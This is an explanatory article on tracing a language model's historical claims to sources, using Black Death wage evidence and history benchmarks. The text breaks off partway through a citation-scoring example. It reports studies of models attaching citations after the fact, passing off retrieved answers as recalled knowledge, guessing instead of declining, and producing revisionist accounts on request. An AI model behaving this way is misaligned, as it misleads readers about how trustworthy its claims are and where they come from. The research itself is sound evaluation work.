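# Grounding a language model's claims about historical patterns in sources that can be checked

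## What would it take to ground a claim about a historical pattern in sources?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text piece by piece, by predicting which piece is likely to come next. When people ask it about history, its answers mix two kinds of statement. A case claim concerns one place and one time, such as the claim that real wages in England dropped by about a fifth in the two years after plague arrived in 1348. A pattern claim describes what tended to happen across many cases, such as the claim that plague mortality raised wages. A reader can look up a case claim, at least in principle, but a pattern claim rests on many case claims and on someone's decision about which ones to include.

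When a model answers without any document to work from, it relies on what is stored in its weights. This is recall, which research papers call parametric knowledge because the weights are the model's parameters. A reader can't trace a recalled wage figure through the weights to the page it came from. The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, the text the model receives, for the model to use in its answer. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) favor this arrangement in *HistoRAG*, a design for retrieval systems that suit historians, because it keeps the archive separate from the model, so a reader can trace a claim back to a document. Training the model further on the same documents would instead store their content in the weights. Even with retrieved passages in its prompt, though,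 a model can still rely on recall and give the answer it would have given without them.

### Four questions about a citation

A citation gives readers a way to check a statement without trusting whoever wrote it. A historian's footnote carries a further promise, that the historian read the source and that it had something to do with the conclusion. Someone auditing a model's cited statement can therefore ask:

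- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Did the model use it?
- Was it a fair choice from the available evidence?

The easiest check is whether a cited source exists. A model working from recall can invent a plausible title, but a reader can usually catch this by searching a library catalog.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines what it means for sources to support a statement, which it calls being "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s*, understood as of a time *t*, is attributable if the system supplies parts *P* of some collection of documents and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must also be a standalone proposition, meaning that someone who knows only the date can interpret it. In the paper's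 example, about the Beatle George Harrison, "He was 25 years old" fails this requirement, and so does "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it leaves out when. The statement that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out meets it. A paragraph with his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports that statement without giving his age, because the hearer can work it out by subtraction.

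By this standard "wages rose after the plague" is not yet ready for a citation. Whose wages, where, and by what year?

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their definition. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. A chronicle that wildly inflates a death toll therefore supports, by their definition, a claim that repeats the inflated number.

Whether a source supports a model's claim and whether the model used that source are separate questions, but the word "attribution" has been used for both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. Corroborative attribution compares content. A source *s* scores 1 for a stretch of output *z* if it corroborates *z*, and 0 otherwise. Depending on the test, *s* corroborates *z* if it matches the wording exactly,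 is a valid paraphrase, or entails *z*. Contributive attribution is about causes. It considers only training documents, and depends on how the same model would behave if it had been trained on everything except *s*. In one version, *s* scores 1 if the retrained model's answer no longer corroborates *z*. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a document from training would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed. If the answer would only change to "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the content is the same.

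A corroborative attribution, such as a footnote, applies to a sentence regardless of which model or person wrote it. A contributive attribution describes how a particular model came to write that sentence.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) adopts two definitions from earlier work for citations of passages in the prompt, as opposed to training documents. A citation is correct if the cited passage entails the claim. It is faithful if it is correct and the passage also causally influenced the claim. In post-rationalization, the model recalls an answer and then attaches a passage that appears to fit, so the citation may be correct but is not faithful. Researchers can look for this by editing the passages and seeing whether the answer changes.

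If a wage figure is in the cited table, how the model arrived at it seems mostly not to matter to a reader checking that single fact. Abbas and colleagues object that a passage has no confirmatory power when the model picked it for agreeing with an answer already in place. Their objection is much stronger for a pattern, because a writer who has decided that plague raises wages and then looks for places where wages rose will find some.

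Historians have thought about how to choose sources fairly for longer than computer scientists have. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann draw on a German tradition, going back to Johann Gustav Droysen's *Historik* of 1857, that separates *Heuristik*, the systematic search for sources, from *Interpretation*, making sense of them. On their account, a historical claim must stay connected to its evidence, and the historian's basis for selecting that evidence must be open to scrutiny. A footnote connects the claim to its evidence but doesn't show which sources the historian found and left out.

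### Wages after the Black Death

One example is the claim that deaths from the Black Death raised real wages (what a wage will buy). *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of the economic literature, reports that the disease reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed between 30 and 50 percent of the population of Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. It left land, buildings and tools intact. In the textbook argument, named after Thomas Malthus, real wages then rise because fewer workers share the same land, so each is more productive and labor is scarcer. In a rival argument in the spirit of Adam Smith, a smaller population makes workers less productive because it leads to smaller markets, less specialization and costlier trade. The claim could therefore have turned out false, and the evidence to test it has to come from particular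 places.

Jedwab and colleagues report that real wages in England fell by about 20 percent in the first two years after the Black Death struck, as prices jumped and a new law, the Statute of Laborers, held money wages down. Real wages then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century. Munro, in *Before and After the Black Death*, calls the idea of an abrupt rise a myth, but accepts that English real wages reached a record peak in the mid- to late fifteenth century.

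Historians disagree about which English workers gained and how to measure the gains. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, regard the trend in men's wages as well accepted but find that some women did not share in the "golden age". Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2026), in *The commercialization of labour markets*, find substantial growth for some workers and no real increase for a large group of others. The standard series also rely on day rates, chiefly from big building projects and large farms, which don't show how many days anyone worked. An income series in *Unreal wages?*, built from the pay of workers hired by the year, implies that estimates based on day rates overstate medieval incomes. "English real wages rose" is a decent summary for many men paid by the day and measured up to about 1450, but it may be wrong for other workers or an earlier end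 date.

The evidence for Egypt is far thinner. Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014), in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, found about a dozen observations of unskilled urban wages for the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries together. They used these and wheat prices from years of normal harvest to build figures for benchmark years. An unskilled worker in Cairo earned 2.0 gold dinars a month in 1323, 2.7 in 1385 and 2.6 in 1430. At their wheat prices, those wages could buy roughly 175, 223 and 140 kilograms of wheat. Compared with 1323, the wage measured in wheat was about 27 percent higher in 1385 and about 20 percent lower in 1430. Measured in the wider basket of wheat, beans, meat, oil and linen that they use for poor households, it was only about a fifth higher in 1385 and about a tenth lower in 1430.

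Pamuk and Shatzmiller also rely on the chronicler al-Maqrizi, whose writings in their view leave no doubt that wages rose after the initial shock. Borsch, in *Subsisting or Succumbing?*, uses new evidence to find that Egyptian wages for unskilled labor fell sharply from the 1300s to the 1400s and stayed very low. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, since much depends on the end date chosen. One possible explanation for a fall is that Egyptian farming depended on irrigation works that needed constant labor, and the shortage of workers let them decay, as Borsch had suggested in an earlier book.

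Spain is the disputed region. Older studies, mostly local ones, list wage increases among the effects of the plague. Álvarez-Nogal, Prados de la Escosura and Santiago-Caballero (2020), in *Economic effects of the Black Death*, agree that money wages rose. Master bricklayers in Murcia earned eight maravedis in the 1390s and eighteen early in the next century. But prices in Castile had multiplied four- or fivefold between 1345 and 1390, and in the national series real wages fell sharply. They hypothesize that this happened because Spain was a frontier economy, with plenty of land and too few people even before 1348, so losing workers broke up the trade between town and country on which incomes depended. The hypothesis fits Spain's low population density, about 9 people per square kilometer in 1300 against about 30 in England and Wales, but they proposed it to explain a single exception that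 had already been found.

### How the pattern can fail when every citation is sound

Suppose a model writes that plague mortality raised real wages after the Black Death and supports this with one case claim for each region. The model has some freedom in how it words the case claims.

| Region | Wages rose | Wages fell | Source for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | From the 1350s to the mid-fifteenth century | 1348 to 1350, by about 20 percent | Jedwab and colleagues |
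| Egypt | 1323 to 1385, by about 27 percent in wheat | 1323 to 1430, by about 20 percent in wheat | Pamuk and Shatzmiller |
| Spain | In the long run | From 1348 to the end of the fourteenth century | Jedwab and colleagues |

Each entry would pass the "According to *P*" test, and in each row a single publication supports both readings. The oddest case is Spain, where Jedwab and colleagues have real wages falling precipitously in their discussion of the first fifty years, but increasing while income per head declined in their discussion of the long run. These passages probably describe different periods, but a model that retrieved only one of them would have no evidence of that. The pattern holds in all three regions if the left-hand readings are cited, and in none if the right-hand ones are. The quotations are accurate, but the coding, the step that turns a messy history into "rose" or "fell",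 is inconsistent. Consistent coding needs a single rule for all regions, fixed before anyone looks at the results, that specifies which workers to include, which prices to measure their wages against, and the start and end years.

Leaving out cases does just as much damage and is easier to do. A report could cite England up to 1450 and Florence, where Jedwab and colleagues give an 87 percent rise in unskilled real wages between 1348 and 1350, but omit Spain. Both citations would still be sound. Other gaps come from the surviving evidence. Pamuk and Shatzmiller note that no wage evidence has turned up for Iraq in this period, and Jedwab and colleagues can point to wage series for only a few parts of Europe. The places with surviving accounts are not a random sample of the places the plague struck, so sampling is a problem even for an honest writer.

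The word "raised" also makes the claim causal, and statements that wages rose after 1348 don't establish causation, however many there are. Jedwab and colleagues found that plague mortality across European cities was not correlated with population size, density or access to trade. The plague therefore struck more or less at random, which makes it easier to attribute later differences between places to it. But in Spain, war between Castile and Aragon and repeated devaluations of the coinage pushed up prices in the same decades. A causal claim about a pattern needs a comparison that separates these influences, and citing the Spanish wage series alone doesn't provide one.

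A model could cite a scholar who asserts the pattern instead of citing individual cases. Pamuk and Shatzmiller write in their introduction that it is well known that wages rose sharply and remained high in both Europe and the Middle East. That sentence would support the claim about as directly as a source can. But later in the same article they report that unskilled workers in Cairo lost some ground between about 1350 and 1450. The source exists, it supports the claim, and the model may really have used it, so a reader would find the problem only by asking whether the evidence was chosen fairly.

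The formal definitions give little help with that question. Worledge and colleagues come nearest with a measure they call attribution recall (unrelated to recall from the weights), which is the proportion of a statement's supporting documents that the system cites. They had in mind cases like drug efficacy, where a reader may want every relevant study. But the measure counts only supporting documents, so a system could score perfectly while leaving out every study that found the opposite, such as Borsch's article on falling Egyptian wages. To ground the pattern, a model would have to cite the list of regions it considered, with Spain included and Iraq marked as unknown, along with the rule for classifying each one as a rise or a fall.

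## How reliable is a model's recall of history, and can that recall be traced?

When a model answers from recall, some of its claims about individual cases will be wrong. Random errors mostly make a real pattern harder to see, but errors biased in the same direction within one region or century can create a pattern that never existed. A reader who can't see where the claims came from is unlikely to notice the error. A history test score broken down by region and period is therefore more informative than an average score.

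### A baseline from 2024

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, dates from August 2024 and is the broadest test of how well models recall claims about particular historical cases. It turns about 36,000 coded facts on more than 600 past societies into multiple-choice questions, using Seshat, a databank of global history that scholars and research assistants compile. Each question names a society, a period and a characteristic, such as writing, and offers four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. The "inferred" answers cover cases where direct evidence is thin and specialists rely on indirect signs. A model therefore has to know both whether a society had the characteristic and how firmly historians know it. The seven models tested received no documents, only four worked examples and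 an instruction to reason like a history expert before answering.

Hauser and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which takes the share of correct responses separately for each of the four answers and averages them:

balanced accuracy = ¼ × (share right when the answer is "present" + the same for "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent")

The averaging matters because "present" is the right answer to 47 percent of the questions. A program that always answered "present" would get 47 percent right but have a balanced accuracy of 25 percent, the same as random guessing. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) to 46.0 percent (GPT-4-Turbo). Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, which covers the same benchmark, lists a plain accuracy of about 53 percent for both Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4-Turbo, only six points better than always answering "present".

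Hauser and colleagues also scored the models on "present" versus "absent" alone, ignoring the distinction between evidenced and inferred. Guessing earns 50 percent on this measure, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 63.2 percent. So even without that distinction, the models were often wrong about whether a society had a given feature.

Scores also differed by region. These are balanced accuracies, in percent, for three of the stronger models:

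| Region | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2 | 49.4 | 43.3 |
| North America | 46.3 | 45.2 | 43.4 |
| Europe | 44.4 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Oceania | 38.0 | 40.5 | 37.3 |

The models score lowest on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, as one might expect from how much scholars have written about each region, but they don't score highest on Europe. More surprisingly, scores fall for later periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3 percent on 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7 percent on the years since 1500 CE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the models cope with the limited knowledge historians have of early societies and struggle with the complexity of later ones. The oldest periods may also be a little easier to score on. Two models got exactly a third for 10,000 to 8000 BCE, the score a model would get by always giving the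 same answer if only three of the four possible answers occurred. That can't explain the whole decline, since GPT-4-Turbo's scores also fell from 45.5 percent in the first five centuries CE to 38.7 percent in the last five.

These gaps matter more than the average score to someone assembling a historical pattern. A list of societies that GPT-4-Turbo compiled from recall would have been noticeably less trustworthy for Oceania than for Mexico or Peru, and a reader could not have seen the difference from the list itself. All seven models are now generations old, so their scores are a starting point for comparison but don't show how well a model released this autumn recalls history.

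### Exams and specialist questions in 2026

Newer models can score very well on school history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving examination in history, the *Matura*, using the official papers and marking schemes from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for the students who sat the exam. These top two models did about as well on Polish history as on world history, while the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on the Polish questions.

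The *Matura* is not a pure test of recall, because every task except the essay comes with source material such as a text, a map or a table. The exam papers and official answers are also on the web, so they may have been in the models' training data. Trzoss and colleagues reply that the models did worst on questions specific to Poland under communism, which memorized answers would not produce. The essay scores provide very little evidence. Some topics required the writer to argue against a thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts, but essays on the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those on the right side.

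One short question, which of three documents was the oldest, is more revealing than the average scores. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks on all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so once. The other four models never did, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best overall score. The models that fell short recognized the documents by name but put them in the wrong order. A claim like "wages rose after the plague" depends on getting chronological order right.

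*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much narrower and harder questions. Its test, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions on the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. One question is how the Qing dynasty's searches of candidates at the entrance prevented cheating. Historians wrote the reference answers and 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. The score adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, subtracts penalties for faults such as invented facts, and divides by the maximum available.

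Qwen3-235B in thinking mode scored highest of 18 models on questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, with 28.1 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode 14.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 13.0. Scores also depended on the prompt, and one that called for professional treatment raised Kimi K2's from 22.8 to 36.1.

A score of 28 mainly reflects omissions rather than false statements. Models earned points for including what the historians had listed, and the two leading models triggered each type of penalty in 5 percent of cases or fewer. Models were weakest at bringing together conflicting views, where most met only 2 to 12 percent of the criteria and the best met 23 percent. That is a serious gap for a disputed pattern like the one about plague and wages, where a good answer has to mention that scholars disagree about Egypt.

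Gao and colleagues also had about 20 history professors and doctoral students answer questions, either unaided or with books. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning and on imitation examination essays, but on terms and facts they lagged far behind the historians who had books. The ranking calls for some caution because the answers were marked by a model, DeepSeek-R1, and a version of that model was also among the best-scoring candidates. On a sample of 50 answers, its marks correlated at 0.77 with those of historians.

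Models of roughly the same generation score 97 percent on one history test and 28 percent on another. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fall sharply when questions are absent from the training data, when they move from Western to global history, and when answers are open instead of multiple-choice. The *Matura* fits this pattern only in part, since most of its marks are for open answers. Like the easier tests, however, it covers familiar material, and it also includes much of the evidence. Hutchinson concludes that leading models still can't reason historically, but he submitted the article in November 2025, and the best models have changed several times since.

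### When errors lean one way

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) test whether models' errors about politically contested history lean in one direction, which neither of those tests does. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one of the kind that governments or ideological movements have promoted. They then asked models about each event in 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged which account each response was closer to.

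With neutral prompts, the share of responses that a majority of judges did not place closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one ranged from 10.6 percent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 percent for Mistral-7B. Few responses endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often, they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid. The format made a large difference. Social posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most such responses, while fact checks and textbook passages produced among the fewest. One prompt asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957. The event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded, but the label described a dam that burst and swept away villages.

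A model can give different versions of the same event depending on what kind of text someone asks for. A researcher who collects cases from a model's recall would be wise to ask for all of them in the same dry format.

When prompts explicitly requested the revisionist version, the models produced it 81 to 97 percent of the time. That measures compliance more than recall, because a model can know the facts and still write what the user asked for. The neutral results have a milder version of the same problem, since a debate prompt invites both sides. Ortu and colleagues also assembled the accounts without professional historians, and 84 percent of the events come from seven countries. Iran's rate, the highest of any country, is based on a single event. The five models were mid-sized, so the percentages don't carry over to the leading models, though the effect of format seems worth testing there.

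The clearest case of models creating a false historical pattern concerns the weather. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) showed six models quotations from chronicles, diaries and newspapers, most of them in German, and asked for a temperature rating from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). Climate historians had already rated the months described on the same scale. Creanga and Dinu subtracted the experts' rating from the model's for 702 quotations dated between 1500 and 2000, and checked whether the difference changed with the calendar year.

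Relative to the experts' ratings, every model's ratings grew warmer for later quotations, by between 0.13 points per century (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Gemini rated sixteenth-century quotations 0.33 points too cold on average and those from 1900 to 1949 about 1.01 points too warm. A chart of Gemini's ratings would therefore show more than a point of warming that is absent from the experts' ratings. The drift explains only 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the errors on individual quotations, but it matters because people establish patterns by averaging over many cases, which cancels the random errors and leaves the drift.

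Creanga and Dinu attribute the drift to an assumption about the present that overrides the text. Their evidence is that the drift stayed about the same when they removed years and calendar markers from the quotations and reran four of the models. This rules out a model simply adjusting for a stated date, but it doesn't quite establish their explanation, because an assumption applied equally to every quotation would shift all centuries by the same amount. Something in the text must still vary with the period, such as spelling, the style of newspaper reports, or what writers meant by a severe frost. They acknowledge several of these possibilities, and that their quotations from after 1900 were less evenly balanced between cold and warm months than the earlier ones.

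This test shows that a model can carry a systematic error into its reading of a source, and citing the chronicle would not remove that error. The test does not measure how models answer without documents, because they had the quotation throughout.

### How often models guess

None of these history tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. For those, the nearest evidence is a general test of factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a firm that benchmarks models, covers business, law, health, science, software, and the humanities and social sciences. It measures accuracy and also what a model does when it lacks the answer:

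guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. It counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent at its maximum setting, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, the model was wrong on about 12 percent of questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 9 percent, so it guessed on somewhat more than half of the questions it didn't get right. The lowest rates of such guessing on Artificial Analysis' list are 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A low rate doesn't indicate wide knowledge, since the next lowest, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B,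 a very small model.

If Claude Fable 5.2 had the same error rate on history questions as on the whole test, about six of every fifty case claims it recalled would be wrong. That assumption is very uncertain, because the published breakdown doesn't report history separately. The guess rate is useful alongside accuracy because readers can see and allow for a gap where a model declines to answer, like the missing wage evidence for medieval Iraq, but a guess looks like any other case.

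### Why recall leaves no trail

The reader of such a list cannot look up where each recalled case came from, because there is no record to consult. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a document, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this for each batch of documents, altering the same weights each time. No step stores a fact together with its source. If a model can produce a wage for fourteenth-century Cairo, the figure comes from many weights acting together, and those weights also help to produce unrelated text.

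Asking the model for its source afterwards doesn't help much, because it generates the reference in the same way as the claim. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects results from earlier studies of references that models wrote unaided. In those studies, 86 percent of the references, and in one case 91.4 percent, were invented, and between 24 and 46 percent of the genuine ones were misattributed. The figures date from 2023 and 2024 and come largely from medicine, so current models may do far better. Even a genuine and fitting reference would be a new prediction about what source suits the claim rather than a memory of where the claim came from.

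### Searching the training data

If the model keeps no record, one alternative is to search the text it learned from. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (2025), does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more distinctive ones, and retrieves documents that contain them, ranked by relevance to the response. The search covers trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and takes seconds.

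The tool returns textual matches. A sentence about the plague reaching Sicily in October 1347 might match many web pages, and the tool doesn't show which of them, if any, shaped the model's answer. If the model had learned the date from a page that phrased it differently, that page wouldn't appear. The tool's developers warn against reading the matches as causes or as supporting evidence. Still, a match gives a reader a real document to open. Outsiders can't run such a search for models whose makers keep the training data private.

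Influence functions are an attempt to get at causes, or what Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution. Retraining a large model without each document in turn is hopelessly expensive, so an influence function estimates the effect from the finished model. Let *θ* be the weights, *f* a measure of how probable the model finds a particular output, and *L*(*z*) its prediction error on a training document *z*. If training had given *z* slightly more weight, *f* would have changed at the rate

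influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

∇*L* describes how training on the document *z* pushes each weight, and *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists that push. ∇*f* describes how the output responds to the weights. A large positive value for the whole expression means that more training on *z* would have made the output more likely. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

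*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) used a related method to trace facts in a model with 8 billion weights through a training set of more than 160 billion tokens. The passages with the most estimated influence on the model's output often did not state the fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. The overlap between influential passages and passages that stated the fact increased with model size. Still, the document that most influenced a claim about Cairo's wages may not mention those wages, in which case a historian could not cite it as support.

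Influence functions come closest of the methods here to showing a cause, but they give an estimate that relies on approximations at several steps. They also require the model's weights and training data, which outside readers of a commercial model's answer usually don't have.

### Training a model to cite from memory

Huang and colleagues tried to train models to cite the documents they had learned from. They gave every document in a collection a unique title and continued the training of small Qwen-2.5 models on it. The collection mixed Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the models could not have seen before. They then trained the models to cite titles when answering questions, and allowed only titles in the collection, so the models could not make one up.

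Passive indexing, which simply puts the title at the end of each document, barely worked. The alternative, active indexing, adds synthetic exercises in both directions. In some, the model gets a title and answers questions about the document's contents. In others, it writes an answer that combines several documents and names the title behind each statement. The exercises contained about seven times as much text as the original collection.

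Citation precision, the share of citations that supported the statement or matched the reference document, rose as follows in the model with 7 billion weights:

| Questions about | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The improvement is large, but roughly seven citations in ten still fail. A comparison with GPT-4.1 shows that a model can answer correctly without being able to cite the right source. Given three examples to follow, GPT-4.1 scored 93 percent for correct answers about scientific papers and zero for its citations, although Huang and colleagues could not restrict it to the list of titles. Its citation score was higher on Wikipedia, at 23 percent, probably because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. A model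 that has never linked a fact to a document can still cite the right article for a statement about the Statute of Laborers by naming the statute.

Huang and colleagues tested whether active indexing teaches a model more than how to guess titles from a question's wording. They used a model trained only on the invented documents and sorted the questions by how easy the right title was to guess. Precision was 55.9 percent where the title was easy to guess and still about 40 percent where hundreds of other titles looked more likely, so the model had evidently learned real links between facts and titles.

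A model can learn to cite a document that fits its statement even if the document didn't produce the statement. The model writes the statement first and then predicts a title for it, and the scoring checks only whether the titled document fits. The invented documents should provide the best test of whether a particular text produced an answer, because their contents exist nowhere else. A version of the model that wasn't trained on the documents still got 24.2 percent of those answers right, compared with 31.9 percent with active indexing, so many of the correct answers evidently didn't depend on the documents the model cited for them.

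A more modest aim is to have the model indicate when it is relying on recall. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, require a model to support each statement with one of two kinds of reference. An external reference is an extract from a document in the prompt. An internal reference is a passage the model writes from recall, with a score for its confidence that the passage is true. To train the model to give these scores, they had it write several passages on the same question and used the share containing the right answer as the target score.

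They then compared stated confidence with how often the passages were correct. For a trained Llama model with 70 billion weights, the average gap was between 9 and 13 percentage points, depending on whether the documents or the model's own knowledge contained the answer. Confidence scores could help a historian decide which recalled claims about cases to look up first. However, the test questions were general, and a confidence score does not show where to look.

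Shen and colleagues also report that more than 80 percent of their trained models' statements with an internal reference followed from that reference. This figure deserves little weight, because the model wrote both the statement and the passage that supports it, so the passage is not independent evidence.

Readers also cannot rely on the label "internal". Shen and colleagues looked at questions whose answers were in the documents but which the model had never produced when tested without them. If an internal reference contained such an answer, the model had probably copied it from the documents, reworded it, and presented it as its own knowledge. This happened in 5.4 percent of internal references from their trained model with 8 billion weights and 10.5 percent from the one with 70 billion. Other methods produced rates of up to 15.4 percent. Some of these cases may be lucky recall, since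 the models occasionally got an answer right when it was in neither the documents nor their earlier attempts. In the rest, the answer came from a document in the prompt that the reader could have checked, but the model claimed to have known it already.

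## How does a system tie a claim to a retrieved document?

In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020 (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*), a model answers from retrieved passages. Ordinary software can number the passages in the prompt and record which document each came from, so a number in the answer leads back to a particular document. There is no such record when a model answers from memory. The software can ensure that each number matches the right document, but the model writes both the sentence and the number, so it may cite a document that doesn't support the sentence.

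### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used 100-word passages because people can check short passages quickly and more of them fit into a prompt. It also introduced ALCE, a set of general questions and automatic scores for testing how well models cite. Splitting can remove the context that historical evidence needs. If a page names the town and year in one paragraph and gives the wage in the next, a cut between them leaves the wage without a place or date.

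An embedding model, a neural network trained for this job, then turns each passage into a vector. This is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, software converts it in the same way and compares its vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, often by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + …) ÷ (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

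‖*q*‖ is the length of the vector *q*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and a question about wages became (4, 3) and a passage about mowers' pay became (3, 4). The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A passage about church bells at (−3, 4) would score 0.

A high similarity indicates that two texts share a subject, but they may still disagree. "Wages rose" and "wages did not rise" tend to get similar vectors, so a search for one may well return the other. This helps when a historical pattern is disputed, provided both passages are included in the prompt.

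Keyword search works from the words themselves. BM25, a standard formula, adds up a score over each word *t* in the question:

score(*p*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*t*, *p*) × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f*(*t*, *p*) + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × length of *p* ÷ average length))

Here *f*(*t*, *p*) is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the passage *p*, and IDF(*t*) is a weight that is larger for rare words. The constants *k* and *b* limit how much a passage's score rises because it repeats a word or is long. Keyword search is good at finding names like "Murcia" or "al-Maqrizi" but misses passages that use other words for the same thing, which is a particular problem with the vocabulary of older periods.

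Many systems run both searches and pass the top results to a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and scores how well they match. Vector search can't read them together because it converts the passages to vectors before anyone asks the question.

The model can't cite a passage that the search didn't return. For ALCE's ambiguous factual questions, the top five passages from the better vector search contained 56.8 percent of the expected short answers, and the top hundred contained 78.4 percent. For how and why questions from a Reddit forum, the top five keyword results covered only 9.6 percent of the points in the reference answers. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so a system can now include far more than five passages, but the search still has to find the relevant ones.

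ALCE's basic prompt contains an instruction to answer accurately and cite the documents, two worked examples, the numbered passages with their titles, and the question. The model produces citation markers the same way it produces words, by predicting which number is likely to come next. Software can confirm that the number belongs to a passage in the prompt and turn the number into a link, but it does not compare the passage with the cited sentence unless a developer adds that step.

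### Scoring the citations

ALCE adds that step for the purpose of testing. Its entailment checker is a model, written *φ*, that returns 1 if a text implies a statement and 0 if it doesn't. Let *s* be one statement in an answer and *C* the set of passages it cites. The first measure, citation recall (unrelated to recall from the weights), asks whether the passages together support the statement:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and *φ*(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

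citation recall = the average of recall(*s*) over all statements in the answer

The second measure looks for citations that contribute nothing. A cited passage *c* is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other passages can do so without it:

*c* is irrelevant if *φ*(*c*, *s*) = 0 and *φ*(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

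citation precision = the average of precision(*c*) over all citations in the answer

Take a system that has retrieved five passages about England. All five are invented for this example:

| Invented passage | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Between 1348 and 1350 real wages in England fell by about a fifth. |
| B | The Statute of Laborers forbade employers to pay more than they had before the plague. |
| C | English real wages began to rise in the 1350s. |
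| D | The plague emptied many English villages. |
| E | The rise in English real wages ended about 1450. |

The model writes a four-sentence answer, which scores as follows:

| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English real wages fell by about 20 percent between 1348 and 1350. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
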